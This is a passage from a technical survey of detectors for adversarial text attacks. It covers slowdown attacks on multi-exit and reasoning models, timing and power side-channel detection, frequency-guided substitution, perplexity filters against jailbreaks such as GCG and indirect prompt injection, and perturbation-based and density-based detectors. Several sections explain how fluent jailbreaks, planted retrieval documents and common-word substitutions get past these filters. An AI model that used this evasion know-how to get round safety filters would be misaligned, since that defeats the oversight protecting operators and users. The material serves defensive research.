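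Some defences remove the signal altogether. When Coalson and colleagues trained PABEE on attacked texts, a standard way to make a model more robust, it almost stopped using its early exits, and its efficacy on RTE was 0.04. TextFooler then lowered its accuracy from 81% to 8% while the efficacy stayed at 0.04, so even a perfect record of the stopping layer would not have revealed the attack. Varma and colleagues had more success with a different training method, which randomly swapped or replaced about 20% of the words. Gu and colleagues report that this method lowered the average stopping layer under a slowdown attack from 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, but also lowered accuracy on clean texts by 8 to 18 points.

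Because bad grammar seemed to cause much of the delay, Coalson and colleagues also tried correcting the texts before classifying them. They asked ChatGPT to fix 50 WAFFLE texts from MNLI and 50 from QQP, then gave the results to PastFuture. On MNLI, the average stopping layer fell from 11.5 to 7.5 and accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. On QQP, the stopping layer fell from 9.6 to 7.1 and accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. Grammarly's corrections changed the average stopping layer by no more than 0.1 and accuracy by at most four points. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT's corrections take longer than the multi-exit model's average running time, which cancels the time saved by exiting early.

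### From extra layers to extra seconds

Coalson and colleagues timed DeeBERT on a single graphics card and found that WAFFLE increased its running time on all five tasks they measured. The increases ranged from 21% on QQP to 38% on MRPC, both paraphrase tasks. On RTE, the time for the whole set rose by 24%, from 2.75 to 3.41 seconds, although the fall in efficacy implies about a third more computation. The time rose by a smaller percentage because part of it does not depend on the number of layers.

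These timings cover only WAFFLE's texts. TextFooler increases computation on RTE by about 3%, which would add about 2% to the running time if time and computation are related as they are for WAFFLE. Neither Coalson and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues used running time to flag altered texts.

The rest of the service dilutes the delay further. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for a system whose stages run one after another. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes it A times as slow, the total time grows by a factor of

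1 + f(A − 1)

If the classifier takes 20% of a spam filter's time and an attack makes the classifier 38% slower, the whole filter becomes only 7.6% slower. Timing the classifier alone shows the full slowdown, but a customer of a closed service can't do that.

The delay then has to be distinguishable from ordinary variation in processing time. Variation from the server already caused problems for the residual-time detector described earlier, and a multi-exit model adds variation from the texts themselves, because clean texts also stop at different layers. The number of layers also limits how long the delay can be. Suppose that 5% of clean texts and 40% of altered ones run through all twelve layers (the numbers are invented). Flagging all of these texts gives a detection rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The operator can't set a stricter threshold on depth, because twelve layers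 is the maximum. To bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, the operator would have to flag only a random fifth of these texts, and the detection rate would fall to 8%.

Even ordinary words can cause a delay. Coalson and colleagues tried 1,000 random words from BERT's vocabulary and found a common English word that lowered efficacy by 9% when they put it in front of every film review. An honest reviewer whose review starts with that word could look as suspicious as an attacker.

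### Whether the attacker controls the time

WAFFLE shows that an attacker can increase a model's running time. Keeping it normal to avoid a timing detector is probably easier, since TextFooler came close on most DeeBERT tasks without being designed to. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that finds misleading inputs using only the model's processing time.

An attacker without access to a model can develop the texts on a similar one, with mixed results. Coalson and colleagues wrote WAFFLE texts for one BERT-based PastFuture model and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting point. On RTE, efficacy fell from 0.47 to 0.11 on the first model and from 0.50 to 0.25 on the second. When they tested texts written for a BERT-based PABEE model on an ALBERT-based one, efficacy on RTE fell only from 0.22 to 0.21. The attacker's control over a hidden model's running time is therefore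 partial and depends mostly on knowing the model's architecture.

### When the delay is the attack

A slowdown attack can only make a multi-exit classifier run all its layers, so a model that normally uses half of them can take at most twice as long. A generative model, however, can keep generating text until it reaches a length limit, which may be far beyond the length of a normal answer.

Gu and colleagues collect attacks that can greatly increase processing time. In one, changing a single character or token in a sentence raised the running time of three public translation systems by 85% to 3,153% on an ordinary processor. The upper end depends largely on the output limit, which was 500 to 600 tokens in 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models, far longer than a typical translation. Another attack made reasoning models write 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as for normal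 questions. A third, OverThink, placed distracting problems in documents the model reads and increased its reasoning by up to 46 times, but its answers stayed correct, so a monitor that checks only the answers would miss the increase.

Whether a longer computation causes a failure depends on the system around it. Suppose a service must reply within twice its normal time and the model accounts for 20% of that normal time. By the same formula, the service would miss its deadline only if the model took more than six times as long as usual. No attack could slow a multi-exit classifier that much if it normally uses half its layers, but an attack that makes a translation model write twenty times as much could easily do so.

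When users share equipment, a small increase in work can also cause a much larger increase in delay. In one study that Gu and colleagues describe, a device classified easy images itself and sent uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. An attack slightly more than doubled the work sent to the cloud. Because the cloud was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for honest users became about ten times as long.

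These attacks are hard to detect because a difficult but harmless question also takes a lot of processing. The attack that produced 18,759 tokens evaded the detectors tested in the same study more than 98% of the time. Gu and colleagues therefore favour a work budget, a fixed limit on how much work can enter a compute-intensive stage. The operator doesn't have to decide whether an input is malicious, and the limit also works against new attacks.

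A limit on computation has to take effect before or during that computation. Shortening an answer after the model has written it saves no processing time. Capping the number of generated tokens works because each token takes one step, but it doesn't limit the time spent reading a long prompt, which needs its own limit. An instruction to "be concise" is weaker because the model may not follow it and an attacker may be able to remove it. Limits on individual calls can also fail to protect the whole system if an attacker triggers many calls that each stay within the limit.

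Budgets also hurt some honest users. A token limit can cut off a long but legitimate answer, and difficult questions are affected most. In the image system with the cloud model, a set of limits reduced the 99th-percentile delay for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds during a flood of requests, but the cloud refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified users, up from 2.8%. Budgets also do nothing against ordinary misclassification attacks that add little or no work.

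An operator who can see a model's reasoning can check its content as well as its length. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to read each step of the reasoning as the first model wrote it. This monitor checks for six kinds of fault, including loops, invalid logic and drift from the question, and stops the first model when it finds one. In a test on 600 faulty chains of reasoning, it identified the first faulty step 92% of the time. It interrupted about 2% of valid reasoning.

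This monitor does not use processing time. Length alone would probably be a poor guide, judging by the faults Wang and colleagues labelled in reasoning produced under several attacks. Under OverThink, 76.5% of the faults were misunderstandings of the question and 22.5% were drift. Under Deadlock, which traps the model in repetition, 56.2% were loops. Both attacks make the reasoning longer, but stopping a loop is easy to justify, while a long misunderstanding can resemble legitimate work on a hard problem. Wang and colleagues limit their method to models whose reasoning is visible, which excludes closed services that return only a summary or the final answer. The operator also has to run a second model at every step.

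### Power use as a finer measurement

Much of what happens inside a model does not affect its running time. Two inputs can require the same operations on different values and so take the same time, but the chip's power use can change slightly with those values. Power measurements could therefore reveal an attack on a model even if its running time never changes.

In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) tested this idea on two microcontrollers, the small processors in household devices and sensors. They ran three small models that recognised everyday objects, handwritten digits and spoken keywords. They measured power by recording the voltage across a resistor in the supply line while the model ran. Single recordings for clean and adversarial inputs looked nearly identical because noise hid the difference, so they filtered the signal to keep a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the device's own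 activity stood out.

The detector learns only from clean inputs. For each label, the defender records the model processing a set of clean inputs and picks one recording at random as a template. The other recordings show how closely normal inputs with that label match it. When a new input arrives, the detector compares its recording with the template for the label that the model predicted. It flags the input if a t-test, a standard statistical test, shows that a clean input would be very unlikely to match so poorly. This catches an input that the model labels "cat" when the model's internal activity differs from its activity on ordinary cat inputs.

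Paul and Zuzak report 40 missed attacks and no false positives across 318,400 inputs. Their detection rate of 99.984% implies that about 250,000 inputs were adversarial and 68,000 were clean. These results are excellent, but even with no errors in 68,000 independent trials, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about one in 23,000 at 95% confidence. The attacks also made small numerical changes to images and sounds, which is quite different from replacing a word.

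Other detectors use related signals. Paul and Zuzak describe EMShepherd, which records a specialised chip's electromagnetic emissions and trains a second model to separate clean inputs from adversarial ones. Processors also have hardware counters that record events such as failed attempts to find data in fast memory. These counters could give a defender more detail than a single running time, without a resistor or an antenna.

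For this to work on text on a shared server, several more conditions would have to hold. The defender would need a separate signal for each text, but a graphics card processes many texts at once and its power use reflects all of them. The images in Paul and Zuzak's tests had a fixed size, whereas a text can be nine tokens long or five hundred, so the defender would need to pad the texts or keep separate templates for different lengths. The templates would also have to cover the full range of honest writing for each label, including rare words and dialect. Finally, an attacker's replacement of "terrible" with "horrific" would have to disturb the model's activity more than an honest writer's use of "horrific" does.

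The hardware would also have to stay stable. Paul and Zuzak point out that their detector cannot distinguish an attack from a hardware fault, a model update or an ageing device, so the defender has to record new templates after any major change. A large service changes its models and moves work between machines far more often than the maker of a small sensor does.

Their method is meant for people who own a device but can't look inside the model on it, for example because they bought the model under a restrictive licence. A company that runs its own classifier can record the model's internal activity directly, and it can count tokens instead of timing them.

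## Detecting perturbations from word frequency and language-model probability

If an attacker replaces "terrible" with "horrific", an operator can check how unusual the new word is, even if the running time doesn't change. A statistical mark is a property that the operator measures on clean text and then compares with its value in each new input. Two such properties are a word's frequency in the classifier's training data and the probability that a language model assigns to the word in its position.

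### Why substitutes tend to be rare

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared the words that attacks removed with the words they inserted. The attacks targeted RoBERTa, trained on two sets of film reviews, IMDb, where a typical review is a long paragraph, and SST-2, which consists mostly of single sentences. One attack replaced random words with random synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Two others, a genetic algorithm and PWWS, which ranks words by their influence on the model, searched for replacements that would change the model's answer. The table converts the average log frequencies into typical numbers of occurrences in the training data.

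| Dataset | Attack | Replaced word | Substitute | Substitute, ignoring words absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 2,000 | 30 | 81 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 665 | 40 | 55 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 990 | 81 | 148 |
| SST-2 | Random | 221 | 8 | 55 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 81 | 7 | 37 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 122 | 18 | 55 |

The search for a word that fools the model explains little of this gap. The random attack doesn't use the model, yet its substitutes on IMDb were rarer than the other two attacks' substitutes. Most of the rarity probably comes from the synonym lists, because an influential word like "terrible" is common and most of its synonyms are not. Excluding words that never occurred in training makes the gap much smaller on SST-2. For PWWS it shrinks to only 0.4 standard deviations, so a detector that flagged every rare word would flag a lot of unperturbed text.

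### Frequency-guided word substitution, step by step

Mozes and colleagues used this gap to build frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), a detector that tests whether the model's answer depends on rare words. Let φ(w) be the natural logarithm of the number of times a word w occurs in the training data. For each word with φ(w) below a threshold δ, FGWS collects the WordNet synonyms and the nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, then picks the most frequent candidate. It replaces the original word only if this candidate is more frequent.

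This turns the text X into a new text X′, and the model classifies both. If y is the label the model gave to X, and f_y is the probability it assigns to that label, the suspicion score is

s = f_y(X) − f_y(X′)

FGWS flags the text when s is greater than a second threshold, γ.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the altered review is "The acting is horrific and the plot goes nowhere". "Horrific" occurs 90 times in the training data, so its φ is 4.5. The threshold δ is 5, which corresponds to about 148 occurrences. All the other words are more common than that, so only "horrific" is eligible for replacement. Its candidates are "gruesome" with 60 occurrences, "awful" with 2,500 and "terrible" with 3,000, and FGWS picks "terrible" because it is the most frequent. The model's probability for "positive" falls from 0.70 for the altered review to 0.04 for the new version. The score is the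 difference, 0.66, which exceeds the γ of 0.2, so FGWS flags the review.

Now suppose a genuine review reads "A horrific waste of two hours" and the model correctly labels it negative with a probability of 0.93. After FGWS replaces "horrific", the probability is 0.96. The score is −0.03, so FGWS does not flag the review. It flags a text containing a rare word only if replacing that word greatly lowers the probability of the model's original label. The check takes one extra run of the model, far fewer than some other detectors need, and X′ can also serve as a repaired text.

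To choose δ, Mozes and colleagues attacked a held-out set of reviews with a simple method that picks whichever synonym changes the model's confidence most. They compared how well FGWS detected these attacks with δ set at every tenth percentile of word frequency. They set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean held-out reviews. An operator who follows this procedure needs an example attack to set δ, but only clean text to set γ.

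On the test reviews, FGWS had a false-positive rate of 9.3% for IMDb and 11.4% for SST-2. It detected 76–84% of successful attacks on IMDb and 57–66% on SST-2, excluding the attack used for tuning. At target false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, its detection rate ranged from 33.6% to 90.0% on IMDb and from 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the setting.

One of the detected PWWS attacks changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa labelled the altered text negative with a probability of 56.3%. FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", and the prediction returned to positive, with a probability of 99.9%. But "odoriferous" is a poor synonym for "sweet" in a film review, and a human reader would notice it too. A fairer test would use substitutes that fit the sentence.

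### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so unlike word frequency it takes context into account. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard definition for a text of t tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20.

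Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The acting is terrible" probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.02. Their product is 0.00001, so the perplexity is 0.00001^(−1/4), or about 18. If an attacker replaces "terrible" with "horrific", which has a probability of 0.002, the perplexity rises to 32. If the attacker instead writes "terrlble", and it splits into three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.01, the perplexity is 52.

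Perplexity is much more sensitive to spelling than to meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". *SilverSpeak* (2024) reports that look-alike letters have the same effect as typos because they break words into token sequences unlike those in the training data.

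Averaging also hides small changes in long texts. If a substitute is ten times less likely than the original word and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of a text of t tokens increases by a factor of 10^(1/t). This is a 29% increase for nine tokens but only 1.4% for 161. An attacker usually has to change more words in a longer text, which partly offsets this effect.

### Both detectors on the same attacks

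In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) tested FGWS and GPT-2 perplexity on the same attacks. Two of these, BAE and a strict version of TextFooler, produce less conspicuous substitutes than PWWS and the original TextFooler. BAE hides a word and uses BERT to generate replacements that suit the context (*Robust Text Classification*, 2023). Morris and colleagues made the strict version by tightening TextFooler until people agreed that the meaning was preserved. The table gives detection rates for attacks on BERT at a false-positive rate of 10%, where random flagging would also detect 10% of attacks.

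| Attack | IMDb: FGWS / perplexity | AG News headlines: FGWS / perplexity | SST-2: FGWS / perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.6% / 48.7% | 82.4% / 75.7% | 60.8% / 31.7% |
| PWWS | 88.2% / 37.8% | 91.0% / 70.8% | 79.9% / 29.2% |
| BAE | 62.1% / 27.0% | 64.3% / 31.2% | 34.7% / 22.2% |
| Strict TextFooler | 72.6% / 24.5% | 63.8% / 32.8% | too few successes |

FGWS beats perplexity in every comparison in the table, but both do worse when the substitutes fit the sentence. On news headlines, perplexity detects three-quarters of the ordinary TextFooler attacks but only a third of the strict ones. Part of its success against the ordinary attacks therefore comes from detecting clumsy English. FGWS also had an advantage because Yoo and colleagues tuned its frequency threshold on examples of each attack but did not tune perplexity this way. Their own detector, which uses the classifier's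 internal features, had a higher AUC than both in nearly all of their tests.

### Perplexity filters for prompts

Most recent work on perplexity concerns jailbreaks of chatbots, but it also shows which kinds of text perplexity can detect. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two filters against GCG, an attack that adds a string of about 20 optimised tokens to a forbidden request. The string usually looks like gibberish. The whole-text filter flags a prompt if its perplexity is higher than that of every request in a reference set without such strings. The windowed filter splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk's perplexity is higher than that of every chunk in the reference set. Checking chunks separately prevents a short stretch of nonsense from being averaged out by a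 long, ordinary request.

Across five open models, at most 1% of the attacks got past the whole-text filter and none got past the windowed one. The filters also flagged an average of 6.3% and 8.9% of ordinary instructions, respectively.

Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of their GCG prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000, but some clean prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Single words and short phrases caused many of these high scores, especially when they contained code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words. The attack prompts were long, so the researchers trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which read like normal prose.

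Perplexity varies just as widely in real traffic. *AutoDAN* (2023) reports a median of 126 for over 20,000 user prompts, measured with the open model Vicuna-13B, and a tenth of the prompts scored above 884. A filter that flags only the top 1% of such traffic would need a much higher threshold.

### Fluent attacks

Attackers now have methods that produce readable text, and Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* that several newer jailbreaks avoid perplexity filters for this reason. These filters can still catch some readable attacks. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) tested a filter on slowdown attacks, which are prompts that make a model write far too much. With its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 735 real user prompts, the filter flagged all of the random-looking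 attacks and about two-thirds of the natural-reading ones.

Other fluent attacks have lower perplexity than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied documents planted for AI systems that look up sources before answering. On one dataset of questions, the clean documents had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while the planted ones clustered around 12.2. Detection by perplexity had an AUC of 0.548, close to chance. A filter that flagged unusually low perplexity instead of high perplexity would penalise clear, well-written documents.

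The results were no better for instructions hidden in emails and calendar entries. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks that had not been designed to evade it. The attacks still succeeded 65.4%, 97.8% and 99.8% of the time.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, deliberately built a test in which clean prompts had about the same perplexities as fluent attacks. The AUC of whole-text perplexity was between 0.46 and 0.51 on six open models, as the design ensured. Windowed perplexity still reached 0.77 to 0.91, so some local signal remained. The researchers then tried a detector that adds up small deviations. At each token t it computes Z_t, which measures how far the model's uncertainty about the next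 token lies above its normal level, and updates a running total:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

A single surprising token raises the total only briefly, but a long run of uncertain tokens pushes it over the threshold. The detector's AUC was 0.82 to 0.91, higher than that of windowed perplexity on four models, about equal on one and lower on one. The detector suits attacks that append a long string. It would probably miss a single substitute such as "horrific", which would affect only a few values of Z_t.

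### Cheap checks on characters and spelling

Character checks need no language model. Unicode assigns most letters to a script, such as Latin, Greek or Cyrillic, so a program can flag any word that mixes scripts. This catches "terrible" with a Cyrillic "е" at the end without flagging normal Russian sentences. It misses words made up entirely of look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic "асе", which looks just like the English word "ace". It can also wrongly flag "μg" for micrograms if the writer typed a Greek mu.

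When checking text for invisible characters added by an attacker, the neighbouring characters matter more than the total count. A rule that flags joiners and non-joiners only between Latin letters avoids most false alarms from emoji and Persian text. A broader rule that flags any invisible character can still raise false alarms on text copied from web pages, since some pages contain invisible hyphens that mark where a long word may break.

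A dictionary check catches misspellings but misses synonym substitutions, and it also flags names and new slang. Mozes and colleagues tested a related method, which replaces only words missing from the training vocabulary, against FGWS. They compared the two using F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. For PWWS attacks on an older type of network trained on IMDb, F1 was 41.7% for the vocabulary method and 77.4% for FGWS. Most of the attacks' substitutes were real words that appeared in the network's training data, though rarely.

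*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting characters per token, a simpler form of the token-count check described earlier. In the film review, two typos lower this ratio from 5.3 to 3.7. Heavy obfuscation can lower it to about one, so the measure is more useful against heavy obfuscation than against a single typo.

### Honest writers with unusual words

A reviewer might write "The acting is execrable and the plot goes nowhere". If the model has learned the word "execrable", replacing it with "terrible" changes the prediction little, and FGWS doesn't flag the review. If the word was rare in the model's training data and the model labels the review positive, the replacement changes the label and FGWS flags an unperturbed text. This counts as a false positive, but the flag is still useful because the original label was wrong. FGWS can't distinguish this case from an attack, since an attacker could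 submit the same sentence.

Alarms caused by bad synonyms are less useful. In one enthusiastic IMDb review, FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree" and "Munich" with "Germany", among other changes. The model's prediction changed from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative, so FGWS flagged a clean review that the model had classified correctly. In another false alarm, FGWS replaced the skateboarder Tony Hawk's name with "kevin pitch".

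Medical notes are full of abbreviations such as "pt c/o SOB" (the patient complains of shortness of breath). Such a note looks abnormal by every measure in this section if the clean statistics come from film reviews. Collecting those statistics from medical notes solves much of the problem for perplexity and dictionary checks, but FGWS also relies on word vectors, which place words close together when they occur in similar contexts. Opposites are therefore often neighbours. FGWS could replace "hypotension" (low blood pressure) with the more common "hypertension" (high blood pressure), and a correct change in the model's answer would then look like evidence of an attack.

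A Scots reviewer who writes "The actin's pure mince an the plot gangs naewhere" uses several words missing from a standard English dictionary, and a model trained mainly on standard English would assign them low probabilities. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to identify machine-written text, performed worse on non-English text with GPT-2 than with a model trained on more varied data. An acceptable overall false-positive rate can hide frequent errors on dialect text. If 2% of clean reviews are in dialect and a filter flags 60% of those and 4% of the rest, the overall rate is 5.1% (again with invented numbers).

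Someone writing in a second language may combine common words in unusual ways. "The acting are terrible and the history goes to nowhere" contains no rare words for FGWS to replace. Its grammar would still raise perplexity, and the rise would be larger in a windowed filter than in a whole-text one.

FGWS also struggles to detect attacks that use common words. In one IMDb review, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from negative to positive. "Ancient" occurred about 160 times in the training data, compared with about 3,070 for "old", but this was still above the threshold. FGWS replaced nothing, so X′ was identical to X and the suspicion score was zero. An attacker can aim for this result, and *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) suggests this as one reason FGWS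 did poorly against attacks designed to evade it. But when Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original words, the attacks had fewer candidates and became considerably weaker.

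## Detecting perturbations from the model's own reactions

Word frequency may not reveal an attack that uses only common words, but the attack still has to change the model's answer. Another group of detectors therefore tests how stable that answer is. Some remove or replace words and record how the model reacts, while others compare its internal state with those produced by clean texts. Most of these detectors rely on how attacks usually end.

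### Where an attack stops

TextFooler and similar attacks change one word at a time and stop as soon as the label flips. More changes would take more queries and make the text look stranger, so an attacker who doesn't expect a detector has no reason to continue. The new label therefore tends to depend on a few replaced words, and the text tends to lie near the decision boundary, the set of points in the model's internal space where two labels score equally.

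A model computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. If f(x)_y is the logit of label y, and y* is the label that the model predicts, the margin is

m(x) = f(x)_y* − max f(x)_y, with the maximum over all other labels y

With two labels, a margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a margin of 3 to about 95%.

A model's label for a text can depend on a few words even when the margin is large. Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, give the example of a film review that begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and, in a later sentence, "sick" to "silly". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, then labelled the review positive with a margin of 4.02, or a probability of 98%. Yet hiding "tough" from the model brought back the negative label,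 with a margin of 3.64. Hiding "worst" in the original review left the label negative and only reduced the margin from 6.89 to 3.43, because the rest of the review was hostile too.

### Removing one word at a time

Mosca and colleagues turned this difference into a detector called word-level differential reaction (WDR). It replaces each word in turn with a token for an unknown word and records what remains of the margin:

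WDR(xᵢ) = f(x∖xᵢ)_y* − max f(x∖xᵢ)_y, with the maximum over all other labels y

Here x∖xᵢ is the text without the word xᵢ, and y* is still the label of the full text. A negative score means that removing the word changed the label. WDR sorts the scores, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and passes it to a classifier of 29 shallow decision trees trained on clean and attacked texts. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, one for the full text and one with each word removed.

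The table applies WDR to the film review from the running example. The margins are invented, but those for "terrible" and "nowhere" in the original review match the probabilities in the earlier TextFooler example.

| Hidden word | Original review, margin for "negative" | Altered review, margin for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.18 | 0.85 |
| terrible / horrific | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| nowhere | 2.20 | 1.60 |
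| plot | 3.05 | 0.80 |

The original review stays negative whichever word is missing. The altered review turns negative without "horrific", which gives it away.

The scores 0.32 and −0.32 are opposites because hiding "terrible" in one review and "horrific" in the other leaves the same text, so the model must make the same prediction for both. When an attack replaces a single word and there are two labels, hiding that word exposes the attack only if the remaining words support the original label. "The acting is terrible" may not meet this condition, since the words left after hiding "terrible" aren't negative. If the model then predicts "positive", the clean review wrongly gets a negative score and the altered one a positive score.

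WDR performed worse on short reviews in tests. Mosca and colleagues trained it on long IMDb reviews attacked with PWWS, then tested it on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. It still detected 85.1% of attacks, but its F1 fell from 92.1% to 74.1%, which implies that it flagged more than a third of the clean reviews. They explain that a short review, like an attacked one, may contain only a few words that matter.

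On IMDb, WDR detected 95.2% of PWWS attacks on DistilBERT and flagged 10.5% of clean reviews. A lower threshold raised these rates to 98.4% and 17.7%. The detector also worked on BERT and on news headlines without retraining, with F1 above 92% in both cases. Mosca and colleagues found that three positions in the sorted list of scores influenced the detector most, which fits their view that attacks usually need to replace only two or three words.

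### Voting over random synonyms

Some attacks need several replaced words to work together, so a detector can also disturb many words at once. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* describes one such detector, RS&V. The idea came from a test of an older type of network on 1,000 news items. Hiding a random 40% of the words left accuracy on clean items above 90% and restored the correct label for about half of the items altered by TextFooler. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than hiding them because it preserves more of the meaning.

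RS&V first excludes the most frequent words, such as "the". It then picks other words at random, equal in number to 60% of the text (80% for IMDb), and replaces each with a random synonym. It repeats this k times, giving the copies x₁ to x_k, and adds up their logits:

y_vote = the label y with the largest Σ f(xᵢ)_y

If y_vote differs from the label of the original text, RS&V flags the text. The operator can also use y_vote as the corrected label. With k = 25, the method runs the model 26 times, regardless of the text's length. Accuracy improved as k rose to about 10 and then levelled off.

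Many of the copies read badly, but they serve only as input to the model. In one example, TextFooler had altered a technology story about a browser flaw so that the model labelled it world news with a probability of 54.2%. One of the copies RS&V produced contained "a security flaw that blue users at risk", with "blue" in place of "puts". The combined vote still gave the correct label a probability of 93.6%. Poor synonyms are a serious problem for frequency-guided substitution, which makes only one replacement text, but they do less damage when RS&V combines the votes from 25 different copies.

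RS&V needs no training and no examples of attacks. However, it outputs only yes or no, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has no threshold to adjust. The margin of the summed logits could probably serve as a suspicion score.

### Measuring distance from clean texts

Robust density estimation (RDE), the detector that Yoo and colleagues tested against perplexity, avoids the extra runs. Just before BERT chooses a label, it represents the whole text as 768 numbers, called features. The features of clean texts with the same label tend to form a cluster. RDE looks for texts that lie outside their label's cluster, as an altered review often does when it has only just crossed the boundary into a new label.

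For each label k, RDE fits a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k to the features of clean training texts. When a new text has features z and the model predicts label k, its suspicion score is the negative logarithm of the density at z:

s(x) = ½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k) + ½ ln det Σ_k + constant

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. Suppose there were only one feature, and positive reviews had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A clean review at 2.4 would be 0.8 standard deviations from the mean and contribute 0.32 to the score. An altered one at 0.5 would be 3 standard deviations away and contribute 4.5.

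The calculation becomes unreliable with 768 features because clean texts hardly vary in some directions. The variances there are around 10⁻¹², and dividing by such small numbers magnifies tiny errors. RDE therefore reduces the features to 100 using kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the linear and curved patterns that vary most among clean texts. It also uses the minimum covariance determinant, which fits the distribution to the most compact subset of the data, by default a little over half, so that unusual training texts don't stretch the cluster.

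These repairs matter most on difficult data. At a 10% false-positive rate, the plain normal distribution detected 33.3% of TextFooler attacks on BERT with the short SST-2 reviews. Reducing the features raised this to 61.3%, and the second technique raised it to 66.1%. On IMDb, the full method detected 96.6% of TextFooler attacks and 98.8% of the strict version. Fitting the distributions took about 25 seconds and needed no adversarial examples. At run time, RDE needs only the classifier's usual single run.

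Detection is also weaker on short texts. On SST-2, RDE detected only 54.3% of PWWS attacks and 48.0% of BAE attacks on BERT. Yoo and colleagues suggest that sentence length is the cause.

### Detectors built for images

The plain normal distribution that RDE improves on comes from image recognition. *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (Raina and Gales, 2022) tested this method, called Mahalanobis distance, on text, along with another image method that measures the model's uncertainty. On IMDb, Mahalanobis distance had an F1 of 0.77 and uncertainty 0.75, compared with 0.87 for frequency-guided substitution. On news headlines, the figures were 0.78, 0.75 and 0.89. A detector that flags every text in a balanced test set gets an F1 of 0.67, so the image methods did only modestly better than that. However, uncertainty was the best method on one of the five datasets.

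Raina and Gales attribute the difference to the discrete input of a text model, which rules out the tiny changes that image attacks use. On a model that classifies emotions in tweets, word substitutions moved the word vectors about nine times as far as an artificial attack that could change the vectors directly. They expected such large jumps to leave traces, or "residue", in features that the model barely uses for its answer. The linear classifier they trained on the features to detect this residue had an F1 of 0.91 on IMDb and 0.95 on news headlines. The classifier adds almost no computation but needs adversarial examples for training.

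To check the explanation, they reduced each pixel value in the images to four levels and attacked the images by substituting values. Residue detection then beat Mahalanobis distance, 0.84 to 0.72. On ordinary images, Mahalanobis distance was best and residue detection worst. This supports the view that residue detection works well on text because the input is discrete, not because of something particular to language.

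Yoo and colleagues got better results with the image method. Even the plain normal distribution had a higher AUC than frequency-guided substitution in most cases. The choice of attack explains part of the disagreement. Raina and Gales used a PWWS-style attack for their classification tasks, and Yoo and colleagues also found that frequency-guided substitution detected more PWWS attacks on IMDb, 88.2% against 75.7% at a 10% false-positive rate. Image detectors work poorly on text in their original form, but RDE, a modified version of one, works well on longer texts.

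### Masking the most important words

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS) combines word removal with internal features. It masks only the words most likely to matter and measures how far the model's representation of the text moves, even if the label stays the same. Tuck and Verma released the method in 2025 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026.

It first runs the text T through the model and averages the token representations in the last layer to get a vector e(T). It then computes how sensitive the model's loss ℓ, a measure of its error relative to the predicted label, is to each token's input vector e_j. The importance of word k is the sum over its tokens:

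α_k = Σ ‖∂ℓ/∂e_j‖

GPS takes the K most important words and masks them one at a time. If ẽ_k is the new vector with word k masked, the sensitivity of that word is

s_k = 1 − cos(e(T), ẽ_k)

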